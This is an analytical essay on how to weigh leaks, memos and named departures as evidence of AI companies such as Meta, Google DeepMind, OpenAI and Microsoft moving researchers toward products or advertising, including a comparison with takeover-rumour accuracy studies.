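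Meta executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60 percent, in one wave in May 2026 and another in November. One human-resources executive expected the layoffs to match or exceed Meta's cuts of about 25 percent three years earlier. On the night of May 19, Meta called off planning for the November wave. The next day, in the first wave, it laid off 10 percent of its employees.

Meta confirmed that the project existed, that it was planned in two waves, and that the most drastic scenarios would have shrunk some teams by up to 60 percent. It said these scenarios included transfers as well as layoffs, and that it had never intended to lay off 60 percent of its whole workforce. It would not say which units were involved.

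This account of what Meta's executives considered in early 2026 is about as solid as reporting from inside a company gets. But it is a poor guide to what happened to Meta's staff, because half of the plan was never carried out. Someone who had seen the same documents in April could have truthfully reported that Meta was planning a second wave of cuts in November, and readers who took this as a forecast would have been wrong. Similarly, if a report says a company "plans" to move researchers to advertising, a reporter still needs evidence from after the plan was due to take effect to show that the company moved them.

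The investigation also contains little about research for its scale. By June at least 11 units, including some research teams, had reorganised into small groups, but a smaller group can keep studying the same questions. Meta said the restructuring had moved thousands of employees to new teams working on priorities that included producing training data for its models. Klaric (2026), in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, reported that infrastructure and product teams had lost 20 to 30 percent of their engineers to labelling such data. Labelling is hardly open-ended research, but these engineers were moving away from products.

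Later coverage made the reason for Zuckerberg's change of course sound more certain than it was. Paul described angry employees, doubtful investors, and internal data suggesting that AI agents were not making staff as productive as Meta had hoped, but Reuters could not determine why Zuckerberg had changed course. The same day, the summary line of Shanklin's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* (2026) attributed the change to AI that "wasn't good enough". Five days later, the summary of Stan's *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (2026) said Meta had cancelled the second wave "when its AI agents underdelivered". Anyone who counted outlets would have thought the evidence for this explanation was growing.

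Klaric added some information by talking to teams that had lost engineers with important specialist knowledge. The newsletter also suggested that Meta had planned to lay off 30 to 40 percent of the whole company, but clearly marked this as a suspicion.

### How often takeover rumours come true

Nobody seems to have measured how often reports of redirected research prove accurate, partly because so few are ever confirmed or refuted. Takeover rumours are easier to check, since a bid either appears or it doesn't. In *Rumor Has It*, Ahern and Sosyura (2015) examined 501 press rumours of takeovers from 2000 to 2011. They traced each rumour from articles in large American newspapers back to the first story that reported it, so that repetitions would not count as separate rumours. They called a rumour accurate if someone made a public bid for the company within a year, whether or not the deal went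 through.

By that standard, 167 of the 501 rumours, or 33 percent, were accurate. The rate depends heavily on the definition. Only 16 percent of the rumours led to a bid within a month, and only 8 percent led to a bid within that time and named the right bidder.

Unnamed sources supplied 92 percent of the rumours. Ahern and Sosyura found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between these and the rest, but only about 40 rumours had a named source. With so few, the odds of a rumour from an unnamed source coming true could have been anywhere from about a third to nearly six times the odds for one from a named source. The study therefore doesn't show that the two kinds of rumour are equally accurate.

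The wording of an article was more informative. Rumours were less likely to come true when the article contained more words such as "maybe", "appears" and "conceivable". The odds of a bid were roughly twice as high when the article mentioned a price, and about 3.7 times as high when it said the companies were already in talks as when it was pure speculation. For example, if a speculative rumour had a 25 percent chance of leading to a bid, an otherwise similar rumour of talks under way would have about a 55 percent chance.

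When the target company confirmed a rumour, the odds were about 3.4 times as high as when it declined to comment. Denials were associated with lower odds, but there were only about 19 of them, too few to rule out chance. A denial like Chen's may well be some evidence against a report, but this study doesn't show how strong that evidence is.

Rumours about large companies and famous brands were less likely to come true, perhaps because newspapers will print a weaker story if many people want to read it. This is a reason to be cautious about reports on Meta and OpenAI. Reporters who were older, had studied journalism or specialised in the target's industry were more accurate. Sosyura told ProMarket that he and Ahern could not separate the effect of a reporter's skill from that of access to insiders, who may prefer to leak to a well-known newspaper.

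The outlet was a less reliable guide. The Financial Times was first to report eight of the rumours, and five of them led to a bid. Reuters was first to report 26, of which five led to a bid, but these numbers are too small to rank the two outlets. They are also of little use in judging an investigation like Paul's, which rested on documents that Meta largely confirmed.

A rumour was more likely to be true if several articles reported it on the day it first appeared. But heavily shared rumours were no more likely to come true in a study by Susan Shu and colleagues, described by Boston College, of more than 300 merger rumours that circulated on Twitter between 2009 and 2014. Several reporters who publish on the same day may each have found a source, while people who share a story usually know only what they have read.

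### Why a third is the wrong number for research claims

The takeover study measures how often takeover rumours came true. About half of the articles were speculation that a company might become a target, whereas the people who spoke to the Financial Times described decisions that they said OpenAI had already made. People describing a past decision can lie or misunderstand it, but their accounts don't become false if an executive later changes her mind.

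Some of the articles that Ahern and Sosyura counted as inaccurate were probably true when they appeared. If two companies hold serious talks that collapse before either announces anything, a true report of those talks counts as inaccurate. By the same rule, a report in April 2026 of Meta's plan for November layoffs would have counted as inaccurate. The economists found that public bids for well-known companies did not collapse more often than other bids, so failed talks are less likely to explain the poorer record of rumours about those companies. The finding doesn't show how many of the remaining two-thirds had no basis.

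Sources also have different reasons to talk. Takeover rumours raised the target company's share price by an average of 4.3 percent relative to the market on the day they appeared, so a shareholder could profit by spreading a false one. Employees who describe a change in research priorities seldom stand to gain so quickly. They may want to justify leaving, help a new employer or win an internal argument, and these motives are more likely to make them exaggerate a real change than invent one.

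On the other hand, a false takeover rumour is eventually exposed when no bid arrives. A reporter who overstates a shift in research priorities may never be proved wrong, since the company can keep its staff lists and chip logs private indefinitely. Reports about research could therefore be either more accurate or less accurate than takeover rumours, so the 33 percent figure for those rumours is not a reliable starting point for judging the OpenAI story. The findings about wording are easier to apply to research reports. A story that names the project, the date and the number of chips refused deserves more confidence than one in which several people say that a team felt neglected.

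## Company memos and announced reorganisations

A memo in which an executive orders a transfer is better evidence than an employee's memory of hearing about the transfer, because the executive has the authority to move people. The memo proves that the executive gave an order or changed who reports to whom, but not what people worked on afterwards or why the company wanted the change.

Suppose an executive announces in a memo that 40 researchers will move from a lab to a group called Applied Research on March 1. Readers can conclude that the 40 will have a new manager, but not whether their work will change. The researchers may keep their projects, in which case little else changes, or the new manager may cancel every project in April. To find out, a reporter would have to ask the researchers some months later or look at what they published next.

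The stated reason for a reorganisation deserves some doubt. An executive writes for staff who have to accept the change, and perhaps for reporters, since memos at large companies often leak. She is unlikely to write that a lab wasted money, even if she thinks it did. Her explanation is more useful when it implies something outsiders can check. If she says she is moving researchers to release models sooner, for example, outsiders can check whether releases speed up.

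Anyone can examine the wording of a post that a company publishes, but a leaked memo usually reaches the public as a few quoted sentences. Companies also make some changes without announcing them, so a list of announced reorganisations is bound to be incomplete. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* (2021), OpenAI closed its first robotics team in October 2020, but the news came out only the following July, after the cofounder Wojciech Zaremba mentioned it on a podcast.

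### Meta's AI teams from 2022 to 2025

In June 2022 Meta broke up its central AI organisation and gave most of the pieces to its product groups, as its chief technology officer explained in a public post (Meta, 2022). The "AI for Product" teams, which worked on user protection, recommendations, advertising and commerce, moved to product engineering. The research lab FAIR joined Reality Labs Research, part of the division that makes headsets, and Meta said the lab's "mission and charter" would "remain unchanged". Jerome Pesenti, who had run the central organisation and planned its break-up, had concluded that a central group found it hard to build AI deeply enough into Meta's products. He left the company.

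The post confirms that AI staff moved into a product organisation responsible for advertising. But these teams were already improving Meta's advertising, so the move may have changed only their managers. FAIR, which did the open-ended research, moved elsewhere.

Some research may still have suffered. Meta credited the product teams with developing advanced techniques. It handed these teams over to product groups on the condition that the groups invest in a "balanced portfolio", both supporting existing systems and advancing the state of the art. Meta set no minimum for either, so outsiders had no way to check whether the groups complied.

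Meta reorganised its AI teams in 2023 to speed up their work, and again in May 2025, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google*. In the 2025 change, Chris Cox, the chief product officer, split the generative AI staff in two. An AI products team took over the Meta AI assistant and the AI features in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. A unit called AGI Foundations took over the Llama language models and work on reasoning, multimedia and voice. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) FAIR stayed outside the new structure, but one of its teams working on multimedia moved to AGI Foundations.

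Cox wrote that he wanted each organisation to have more ownership and fewer dependencies on the others, and Axios described the aim as a faster rollout of products. The multimedia team had moved from a research lab to a group that built models for Meta's products. This fits the definition of redirection, though the move was not toward advertising. Axios did not give the team's size.

Three months later, in August, Meta dissolved AGI Foundations and divided Meta Superintelligence Labs into four groups, according to Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring*, which summarises reports by Bloomberg, The New York Times and The Information. FAIR was the research group, and Alexandr Wang took charge of TBD Lab, which develops the large language models. The leaders of AGI Foundations moved to other projects under Wang, but Capital Brief does not report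 what happened to the multimedia researchers who had joined them from FAIR. By The Information's count, this was Meta's fourth AI restructuring in six months. At that rate, about one every six weeks, some teams may have changed managers several times before their projects changed.

In October 2025 Wang announced that about 600 posts would be cut. Axios, which saw his memo, reported that the cuts affected FAIR, product-related AI and AI infrastructure but spared TBD Lab, which was still hiring. A Greek-language article, Reporter.gr's *Meta*, said just under 3,000 staff remained in the division, so roughly one post in six was cut. Axios gave no breakdown by unit, so the report that the cuts "hit FAIR" could mean that FAIR shrank in line with the rest of the division or by much more. If FAIR had 600 people, for example, losing 100 would match the division's overall rate, while losing 300 would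 halve the lab.

Wang justified the cut by saying that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. Axios reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had worried for months that the existing AI work was not producing breakthroughs. Unnamed people cited by Reporter.gr said that FAIR and the more product-oriented teams had been competing for compute. Both lost staff, so the cut is poor evidence that the product teams had won. The group that gained was TBD Lab, whose job is to make Meta's most advanced models more capable.

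Wang also encouraged the affected employees to apply for other jobs at Meta and expected most of them to find one. A FAIR researcher could have moved to an advertising team this way without the move appearing in any memo.

### The transfers of spring 2026

Meta's largest transfer of staff went mostly the other way, from products toward model development. In March 2026 Maher Saba, a vice-president, announced a new organisation called Applied AI Engineering and asked for volunteers. In April he told staff that Meta was now choosing strong software engineers from across the company and that "the transfers aren't optional". The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard carried the Reuters report on his memo, and Meta declined to comment on it. The unit was to build tools and tests for AI agents, systems that can write code and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Saba expected such agents to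 eventually do most of the work of building, testing and releasing Meta's products.

On May 18 the chief people officer, Janelle Gale, extended the transfers to 7,000 workers, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026). That was more than twice the staff of Meta Superintelligence Labs after the October cuts. Thubron's *Meta is reassigning 7,000 workers to AI jobs* lists four destinations for them. Applied AI Engineering and the Agent Transformation Accelerator were part of a programme called "AI for Work". Central Analytics would track productivity and the performance of AI agents, and Meta had not yet explained what Enterprise Solutions would do.

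Many of the transferred engineers ended up producing training material. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) described elite engineers labelling data in a unit of 6,500 people, and reported that even the chief technology officer had called the reorganisation "atrocious". LatestLY's *Meta Layoffs*, which retells a Business Insider story, mentions employees who expected to tag images and correct chatbot answers. It also quotes a leaked recording in which Zuckerberg said that training models with Meta's own workforce could be a big advantage, but called the idea a "hypothesis".

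Capability research uses labelled data and tests, so on balance these engineers moved closer to it. But according to Bloomberg, Gale's memo said the new groups would focus on "AI-related products, including agents and apps", so an engineer who left Instagram to build an agent that Meta later sells would have moved from one product to another.

The Next Web's *Meta moves 7,000 people into AI roles* pointed out that Meta had not said what kinds of workers made up the 7,000. If a few dozen were FAIR scientists who now label images, Meta redirected those scientists even though most of the transfers were toward model development.

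The marketing agency Elevarus (2026) read the news differently, telling its clients that the teams behind Meta's automated advertising tools were getting a much bigger share of the company's people and that new features would arrive faster. But Thubron does not list advertising among the purposes of the transfers. The transfers might one day help advertising engineers work faster by producing better coding agents, but that is different from moving staff to advertising.

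Meta did not hold everyone to Saba's order. RTTNews' *Meta Asks Some AI Employees To Become Managers Again In New Reorganization* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Meta had let some employees leave Applied AI after they objected, and was asking former managers in the unit to volunteer to manage people again. RTTNews did not say how many left. The spring memos are weak evidence of where people were working by the autumn, because Meta changed its plans afterwards, as it did with the November layoffs it called off.

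### Google DeepMind's change of leadership

Google DeepMind develops Google's Gemini models and also does long-term scientific research. On August 5, 2026, its cofounder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chair of the lab and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over running it day to day as a senior vice-president, reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Google published Pichai's and Hassabis's messages to staff as *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026).

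Pichai wrote that Hassabis's new role as Alphabet's chief scientist would let him focus fully on shaping the future of AGI. Hassabis wrote that he wanted time for "the big picture" and for Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also leads. Kavukcuoglu would oversee the Gemini models, frontier AI research, and the teams for the Gemini app and outside developers. On the same day, Google confirmed that Jeff Dean, who had worked there for 27 years and had been DeepMind's chief scientist, was leaving to start a company with colleagues. Alphabet would not explain what had prompted the moves or why they coincided, according to The Indian Express' *Google AI chief Demis Hassabis becomes Alphabet chief scientist in leadership shakeup*.

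*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites three DeepMind engineers who said that power was shifting from London, where DeepMind began, to Google's California headquarters, and that the parent company was absorbing the lab. One called the change a "small step" in a longer trend. Another said that reporting lines had been moving away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

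The engineers could judge the mood in the lab and might know who now approved their work, but a lab can lose independence and still study the same questions. A single unnamed source made the more direct claim about products, in a Reuters report that The Indian Express carried. The source said that leaders of Google's cloud business had welcomed the appointment and that people expected Kavukcuoglu to steer Gemini in a more product-oriented direction. This forecast concerned models that Google already sold rather than the lab's scientific work, and the business that stood to gain was cloud computing, not advertising.

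An earlier memo supports part of the forecast. In June 2025 Pichai made Kavukcuoglu the company's chief AI architect and asked him to speed up "how we bring our world-leading models into our products", according to Albergotti (2025), in *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*. Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the lab, therefore also has a formal duty to get its models into products. But he reports to the chief executive, and by then he had spent 13 years at DeepMind, where he started the deep learning team. As with Wang at Meta, whether he counts as a "product executive" depends on which part of his job one considers.

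Google also had a technical reason to change how it ran the lab. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, and a spokesperson acknowledged to Nolan that the company needed to improve at coding and agents. A new leader might have moved researchers to those problems to catch up with other labs, even if Google had no products to sell. The memos contain no figures for staff or compute, so they can't show whether he did, or which projects would have lost people.

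### OpenAI's robotics team

In November 2026 OpenAI dissolved its second robotics team. The robotics researchers joined the main research organisation under Mark Chen, and the applied robotics and hardware teams joined the product organisation under OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI confirmed the change to Fortune, and Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026) summarises Fortune's report.

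An OpenAI spokeswoman gave a scientific reason for dismantling the standalone robotics team. She said the company's researchers had expected at the start of the year that robots would need models like the video generator Sora, which has to learn how the physical world behaves to make realistic clips. They had since found that general models such as GPT-6 Astra could control robots directly. OpenAI also told Fortune that robotics remained part of its long-term strategy and that the change would speed up progress (Ryan, *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*).

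Some outside evidence supports this. In a simulation study by the chip company Nvidia, an agent based on Astra succeeded in 74.8 percent of its attempts to handle objects, compared with 51 percent for the best specialised robotics model. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the decision to mean that OpenAI no longer considers robotics a special problem. But he noted that language models are slow and run on distant servers, so a robot that relies on one needs a constant connection. He saw a place for small models that run on the robot, and without a robotics team, OpenAI would have less reason to study them.

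OpenAI was also trying to save money. Altman had told staff to give up "side quests", and the company had dropped Sora to free compute for other work. The scientific and financial reasons are compatible, since a separate team looks like an unnecessary expense if general models can do its job. The case would be clearer if OpenAI had disclosed how many people joined each organisation and whether Chen's new researchers still work on robots.

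Some of OpenAI's earlier moves in robotics were also toward research rather than products. When it closed the first team in 2020, a spokesperson told VentureBeat that other approaches led to faster progress, including reinforcement learning with human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their output. This was then a shift between research topics, though OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT. According to Altman's account in the technology publication The Decoder, the second team grew out of a research programme on simulating the world, and that programme also took in the Sora team after OpenAI shut down its video app, moving those employees from a product to research.

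### Transfers of researchers to advertising

None of these announcements confirms that a company took researchers off open-ended work and assigned them to advertising. Meta's 2022 post comes closest, but the staff who moved to product engineering were already doing applied work. Other evidence from Meta shows that research, compute and new methods reached its advertising business, but not that researchers left a lab to work there.

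MRS Research is a unit in the Meta department that designs the recommendation algorithms for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. That department works closely with the company's advertising division, according to heise's *Meta's new elite AI team to make feed algorithms even more effective*. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the unit started in October 2025 but said a comparable one had existed before in another form. heise thought the calibre of the recruits suggested more than a change of name.

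Meta cut posts at FAIR in the same month, which makes the timing suspicious, but at least two of the new unit's senior people came from other companies. Yang Song, who leads the unit, had worked at TikTok, and Lihong Li at Amazon, according to JawaPos' *Meta Bentuk Lab AI Elite untuk Sistem Rekomendasi* (2026). Hiring from outside adds research near advertising without taking anyone from FAIR. Meta also promised long-term research goals and publication in the unit's job advert. If it keeps that promise, the unit would be more like a lab than a product team. Meta said that MRS Research was not part of Meta Superintelligence Labs.

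Descriptions of the unit's purpose changed as other outlets retold the story. MediaPost's *Meta Unveils 'Elite' AI Research Team, Focus On Recommendations* placed the unit in the division that develops home-feed algorithms and works with the advertising division. Dataconomy described the unit's task as including "ranking related to ad placements". A reader who saw only Dataconomy's version could reasonably conclude that Meta had built a laboratory for advertising.

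Meta announced in *2026* (2026), a post on how AI was helping its business, that in the last quarter of 2025 it had doubled the number of chips used to train GEM, a model that helps decide which advertisements people see. It did not say how many chips this involved or what the added chips had been used for before. They could have been new, and the compute available to FAIR could have grown, shrunk or stayed the same.

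A company can also use research methods in advertising without moving the researchers who developed them. In March 2026 Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said that language models were "not a big part of the work in core ranking and recommendations" and described changing that as a longer-term research effort, according to Digiday's *'Not a big part of the work'*. By October Meta had a system in which language models describe each advertisement by attributes such as brand, colour and style. The system can then estimate who might want a new product before anyone has clicked on it. Matt Steiner, the vice-president for advertising infrastructure, explains how it works in AdExchanger's *Meta Has A New Ad Ranking System Built On LLMs*. His engineers may have worked in advertising all along and adapted models that other teams had built.

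The closest claim about Google comes from one of the DeepMind engineers who spoke to Nolan. The engineer said that in the summer of 2025 the company neglected coding because it was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Search traffic brings in advertising revenue, so if this is true, advertising influenced which abilities researchers worked on. The claim rests on one unnamed person, who did not describe any transfer of staff.

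OpenAI did not give advertising as a reason for its robotics change. The cases at Meta, Google and OpenAI do not show what Amazon, Microsoft or xAI has done, and those last three could have moved researchers without a well-known memo.

In the table, "confirmed" means the company published or acknowledged the change, and "reported" means journalists relied on a leaked memo or unnamed sources.

| Case | What moved | Direction | Evidence | Company's explanation |
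|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2020 | First robotics team | From one research topic to others | Confirmed to VentureBeat nine months later | Other methods gave faster progress |
| Meta, June 2022 | Applied AI teams, including those for advertising; FAIR | Applied teams to product engineering; FAIR to Reality Labs Research | Confirmed in a post by Meta | A central group found it hard to build AI into products |
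| Meta, May 2025 | One multimedia team from FAIR | From the research lab to model development | Reported by Axios from a memo | More ownership, fewer dependencies |
| Meta, August 2025 | The whole AI division, in four groups | Unclear | Reported from a memo and unnamed people, as summarised by Capital Brief | None quoted by Capital Brief |
| Meta, October 2025 | About 600 posts cut in FAIR, products and infrastructure | Toward TBD Lab, which Meta spared | Confirmed; memo seen by Axios | Smaller teams decide faster |
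| Meta, October 2025 | New research unit for recommendations | More research close to advertising; no confirmed transfer from FAIR | Launch confirmed, according to heise | A comparable unit already existed |
| Meta, spring 2026 | About 7,000 employees | Mostly from products toward model development and agents | Transfers of thousands confirmed; the figure of 7,000 reported by Bloomberg from a memo | A top priority needed the strongest engineers |
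| OpenAI, 2026 | Sora team | From a product to research | Confirmed by Altman, according to The Decoder | The video app had closed |
| Google DeepMind, August 2026 | Leadership of the lab | To an executive who also brings models into products | Appointment confirmed by Pichai and Hassabis; turn toward products reported from one unnamed source | Hassabis would concentrate on AGI and science |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Second robotics team | Researchers to the main research group; applied and hardware staff to products | Confirmed to Fortune, according to Infobae | General models can control robots directly |

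## Named accounts by researchers who left

When a researcher describes a former employer under her own name, readers can check when she worked there and in what job. Reporters can ask how she knows what she claims, and former colleagues can contradict her. A false account could also damage her reputation in her field. Readers have none of these checks when a report cites only an anonymous "person familiar with the matter".

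But people who leave are not a fair sample of the staff. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 researchers dislike its direction, and half of them leave within a year, along with 5 percent of the other 900. Of the 95 who leave, 50 dislike the company's direction. Someone who heard only from those 95 would think that more than half of the researchers objected, when one in ten did.

Many people also leave for reasons unrelated to research priorities. Observer's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Faces Wave of Departures After High-Profile Hires* (2025) lists several who left Meta's new AI division that summer. Rishabh Agarwal praised its "talent and compute density" but wanted to take a different kind of risk. Loredana Crisan went to run design at the software company Figma. Polite farewells like these are weak evidence that nothing was wrong, because few people criticize an employer they may need again.

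Researchers who left may be defending their own projects, as Jerry Tworek may have been when OpenAI refused him compute. Their accounts, like those of unnamed insiders, are most reliable on what happened to them and their teams.

### John Langford and Microsoft's AI Frontiers

In November 2026 the computer scientist John Langford announced on his blog that he had left Microsoft. He had joined Microsoft Research, the company's research lab, in 2012 and had been president of a leading machine-learning conference, according to the Indian newspaper Mint. In *The End of AI Frontiers*, Langford (2026) wrote that he and several colleagues had set up the AI Frontiers group within the lab in 2023 because researchers working alone could no longer keep up with organised teams elsewhere. The group had about 50 people and worked mostly on AI agents. Langford and others in New York also looked for better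 ways to design and train models.

In early September 2026 Microsoft moved the group to Microsoft AI, the much larger division that builds the company's own models. Langford found jobs for his staff as best he could and left.

He witnessed some of what he describes, including the move, which he says the group did not consent to. He says that at Microsoft AI he could not get his group's innovations into use "or even seriously considered". He would know this better than anyone outside the division's leadership. He adds that every other founding leader of AI Frontiers "seems to have come to a similar conclusion", though he doesn't name them or say why each one left.

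Langford's account of the division's motives is an inference. He wrote that the leaders of Microsoft AI, several of whom came from the start-up Inflection, believed in "scaling, and aggressively not research". Scaling means improving models by making them larger and training them on more data. He observed these leaders from inside the division for at most about two months. They may have rejected his proposals because they opposed research, because they doubted these particular ideas, or because they had no time for them so soon after a merger. He also wrote of "plenty of evidence that they just did not really want us", but didn't say what it was. Mint found an anonymous commenter who had moved into Microsoft AI from another team and felt the same, but that adds little support to his account.

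Langford was also defending his own group's work. His main example of research that pays is the Full Bandwidth Transformer, a model design from AI Frontiers. He says experiments at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, suggest that a variant might match a model twice its size, which would roughly halve the cost of training and running it. If so, it is odd that Microsoft AI showed no interest. In March 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had named lower costs among his aims for the company's models, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft restructures AI division to chase superintelligence*. The division's leaders may not have believed the result, or they may never have examined it. Only the second explanation would support Langford's account of their attitude to research.

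Microsoft has described the move differently. In a notice dated September 14 on the group's web page, Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers*, the company says that the group is now part of Microsoft AI and will pursue "our same goal of frontier and cutting edge agentic and model research". Microsoft posted the notice about two months before Langford's account, so it is a statement of intent and not a reply to him. Mint reported that the company had not responded publicly to his comments. The page still describes the group's principles and research topics in the same words as the July version, Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2024), but the unchanged description is not evidence that the work had stayed the same.

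Langford and Microsoft could both be right. In the notice, Microsoft promises research on agents and models, and it could keep that promise by continuing the agent projects even if the New York group's work on model design ended. The people who stayed could settle much of this by describing their current work.

Some evidence also counts against the claim that Microsoft AI as a whole rejects research. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* reported that in March 2026 the division hired Ali Farhadi, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna, well-known researchers connected with the nonprofit institute. Nadella had also listed "the next set of research breakthroughs" among his aims. But Hajishirzi had led the development of the institute's open language model, so even a division that wanted only to build larger models would have had reason to hire her. Langford's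 phrase probably overstates the division's hostility to research in general, but it may still describe how the division treated his own research.

### Larger models are not advertising

Both sides agree that AI Frontiers now reports to new managers, so that change is certain. Langford also claims that the group's goals changed from finding new methods to collecting data and building larger models. He doesn't mention advertising.

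The move of AI Frontiers into Mustafa Suleyman's division, Microsoft AI, is poor evidence that its researchers now work on advertising. In November 2025 Suleyman helped shape the search engine Bing and Microsoft Advertising, according to Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*. But in March 2026 Microsoft gave its Copilot assistant a separate head of product, and Suleyman turned his attention to building models.

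Langford's complaint is the opposite of the usual one in that he wanted Microsoft to use his research. He decided against returning to Microsoft Research partly because he thought his work there would have "no path to real use". He also doesn't blame the new managers for a shortage of chips. He wrote that compute was "an often-severe bottleneck" at AI Frontiers before the move, and he gives no figures for what the group received afterwards.

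### Tom Cunningham and OpenAI's economists

Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises a WIRED story. His words reached WIRED through unnamed sources, and readers have only a fragment of the message, so this account is harder to assess than Langford's post. In its favour, Cunningham was writing to people who knew the team and could have recognised a false description.

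Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal message that WIRED saw. He wrote that OpenAI was "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world" and had to take responsibility for outcomes, though it should still discuss hard subjects. Kwon came close to agreeing that OpenAI expected more of its economists than research, but he did not say that it had suppressed any. Rob Friedlander, a spokesman, denied that the company had suppressed research. He said it had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist in 2024, but a larger team could still have less freedom to publish unwelcome results.

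The economists report to Chris Lehane, the global affairs chief who directs OpenAI's lobbying, according to DigiconAsia. That lets Lehane influence the team's research, but doesn't show that he has. In OpenAI's *The "How" and "Why"*, the team lists layoffs and economic disruption among the subjects it studies. A published study with findings that embarrassed the company would be better evidence of independence than this list.

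Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, made a similar complaint when he left in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he said he wanted more freedom to publish, but he also called the company "an exciting place for many kinds of work". His praise makes it less likely that he was exaggerating out of resentment. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI broke up his AGI Readiness team and moved its staff to other teams. Complaints from two named people, a year apart, are better evidence of limits on publishing than either complaint would be alone.

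Neither man described a move toward products. The Financial Times listed Cunningham among the senior staff who left over OpenAI's focus on ChatGPT, but the part of his message that WIRED reported is about advocacy. Before counting a departure as evidence of redirection, it helps to check what the person objected to.

### Yann LeCun and Meta

Yann LeCun, FAIR's founding director, had worked at Meta since 2013. Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that in November 2025 he was preparing to leave and start his own company. Landymore writes in *Mark Zuckerberg's Former Top AI Scientist Reveals Exactly Why He Quit* that LeCun had for years been free to pursue all kinds of esoteric research at Meta. After the reorganisation, he had to report to Alexandr Wang, who is 36 years younger.

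LeCun described the result in an interview with the Financial Times. "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do," he said, a remark The Decoder used as a headline. He granted that Wang learned fast but said Wang had "no experience with research or how you practice research" (quoted in Ngo, 2026, *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'*).

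LeCun is a good witness to his own loss of freedom, and few people know more about running a corporate research lab. But he had lost authority to the man he was criticising. He also has a commercial interest in the dispute, because his start-up pursues an alternative to the language models Meta was concentrating on. Meta had kept FAIR open, and LeCun objected to the people who now directed FAIR's work and to their bet on language models. Neither objection is a claim that Meta moved researchers to advertising.

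He also said that the test results Meta published for its Llama 4 model were misleading. Outsiders can investigate this claim without trusting him by running the released model on the same tests.

### Zoë Hitzig and advertising at OpenAI

Of the four, only Zoë Hitzig left over advertising. She resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, as the first advertisements appeared in ChatGPT, and explained why in a New York Times essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit." According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she had been a researcher there for two years, guiding safety policies and helping to shape how the company built and priced its models.

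People have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, creating what Hitzig calls an "archive of human candor". The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* summarises her argument that a company using this archive to sell advertising could manipulate its users. She accepts that models are expensive to run and doesn't object to advertising as such. OpenAI had promised in January that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would keep conversations private from advertisers, but Hitzig does not trust it to keep these promises once it depends on advertising revenue.

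This is mostly a prediction about OpenAI's future conduct. Her work on pricing may have taught her how executives thought about revenue, which makes her opinion worth more than an outsider's. She also believes that OpenAI may have lost interest in some of the larger questions AI raises for society. If she is right, its research goals may have changed, but she could believe this without having seen any researcher move to the advertising business. Her resignation confirms that one well-placed researcher considered advertising a serious danger, but it doesn't show that OpenAI took staff or chips from research to build its advertising business.

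### What former staff cannot say

Technology companies usually require new employees to sign a confidentiality agreement that covers internal information for as long as it remains secret. This normally includes staff lists and records of computing use. A former researcher can therefore say that management stopped valuing research, but may face a lawsuit for publishing the figures that would prove it. This may be one reason farewell posts contain many opinions with few figures to support them.

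A non-disparagement agreement goes further, because it forbids even criticism that is true and reveals no secret. From at least 2019, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign one. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for some made up most of their wealth. The terms also forbade disclosing that the agreement existed. The public learned of it in May 2024, after Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign, shared details with the journalist Kelsey Piper of Vox. Altman apologised. OpenAI said it would not take back vested shares, and it released most former staff from the agreement.

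Some people had spoken out anyway, including Jan Leike, a head of safety research who resigned that month. But the silence of others who left OpenAI before then is not evidence that they were content. Former employees who still own shares also have a financial reason not to damage the company, with or without an agreement.

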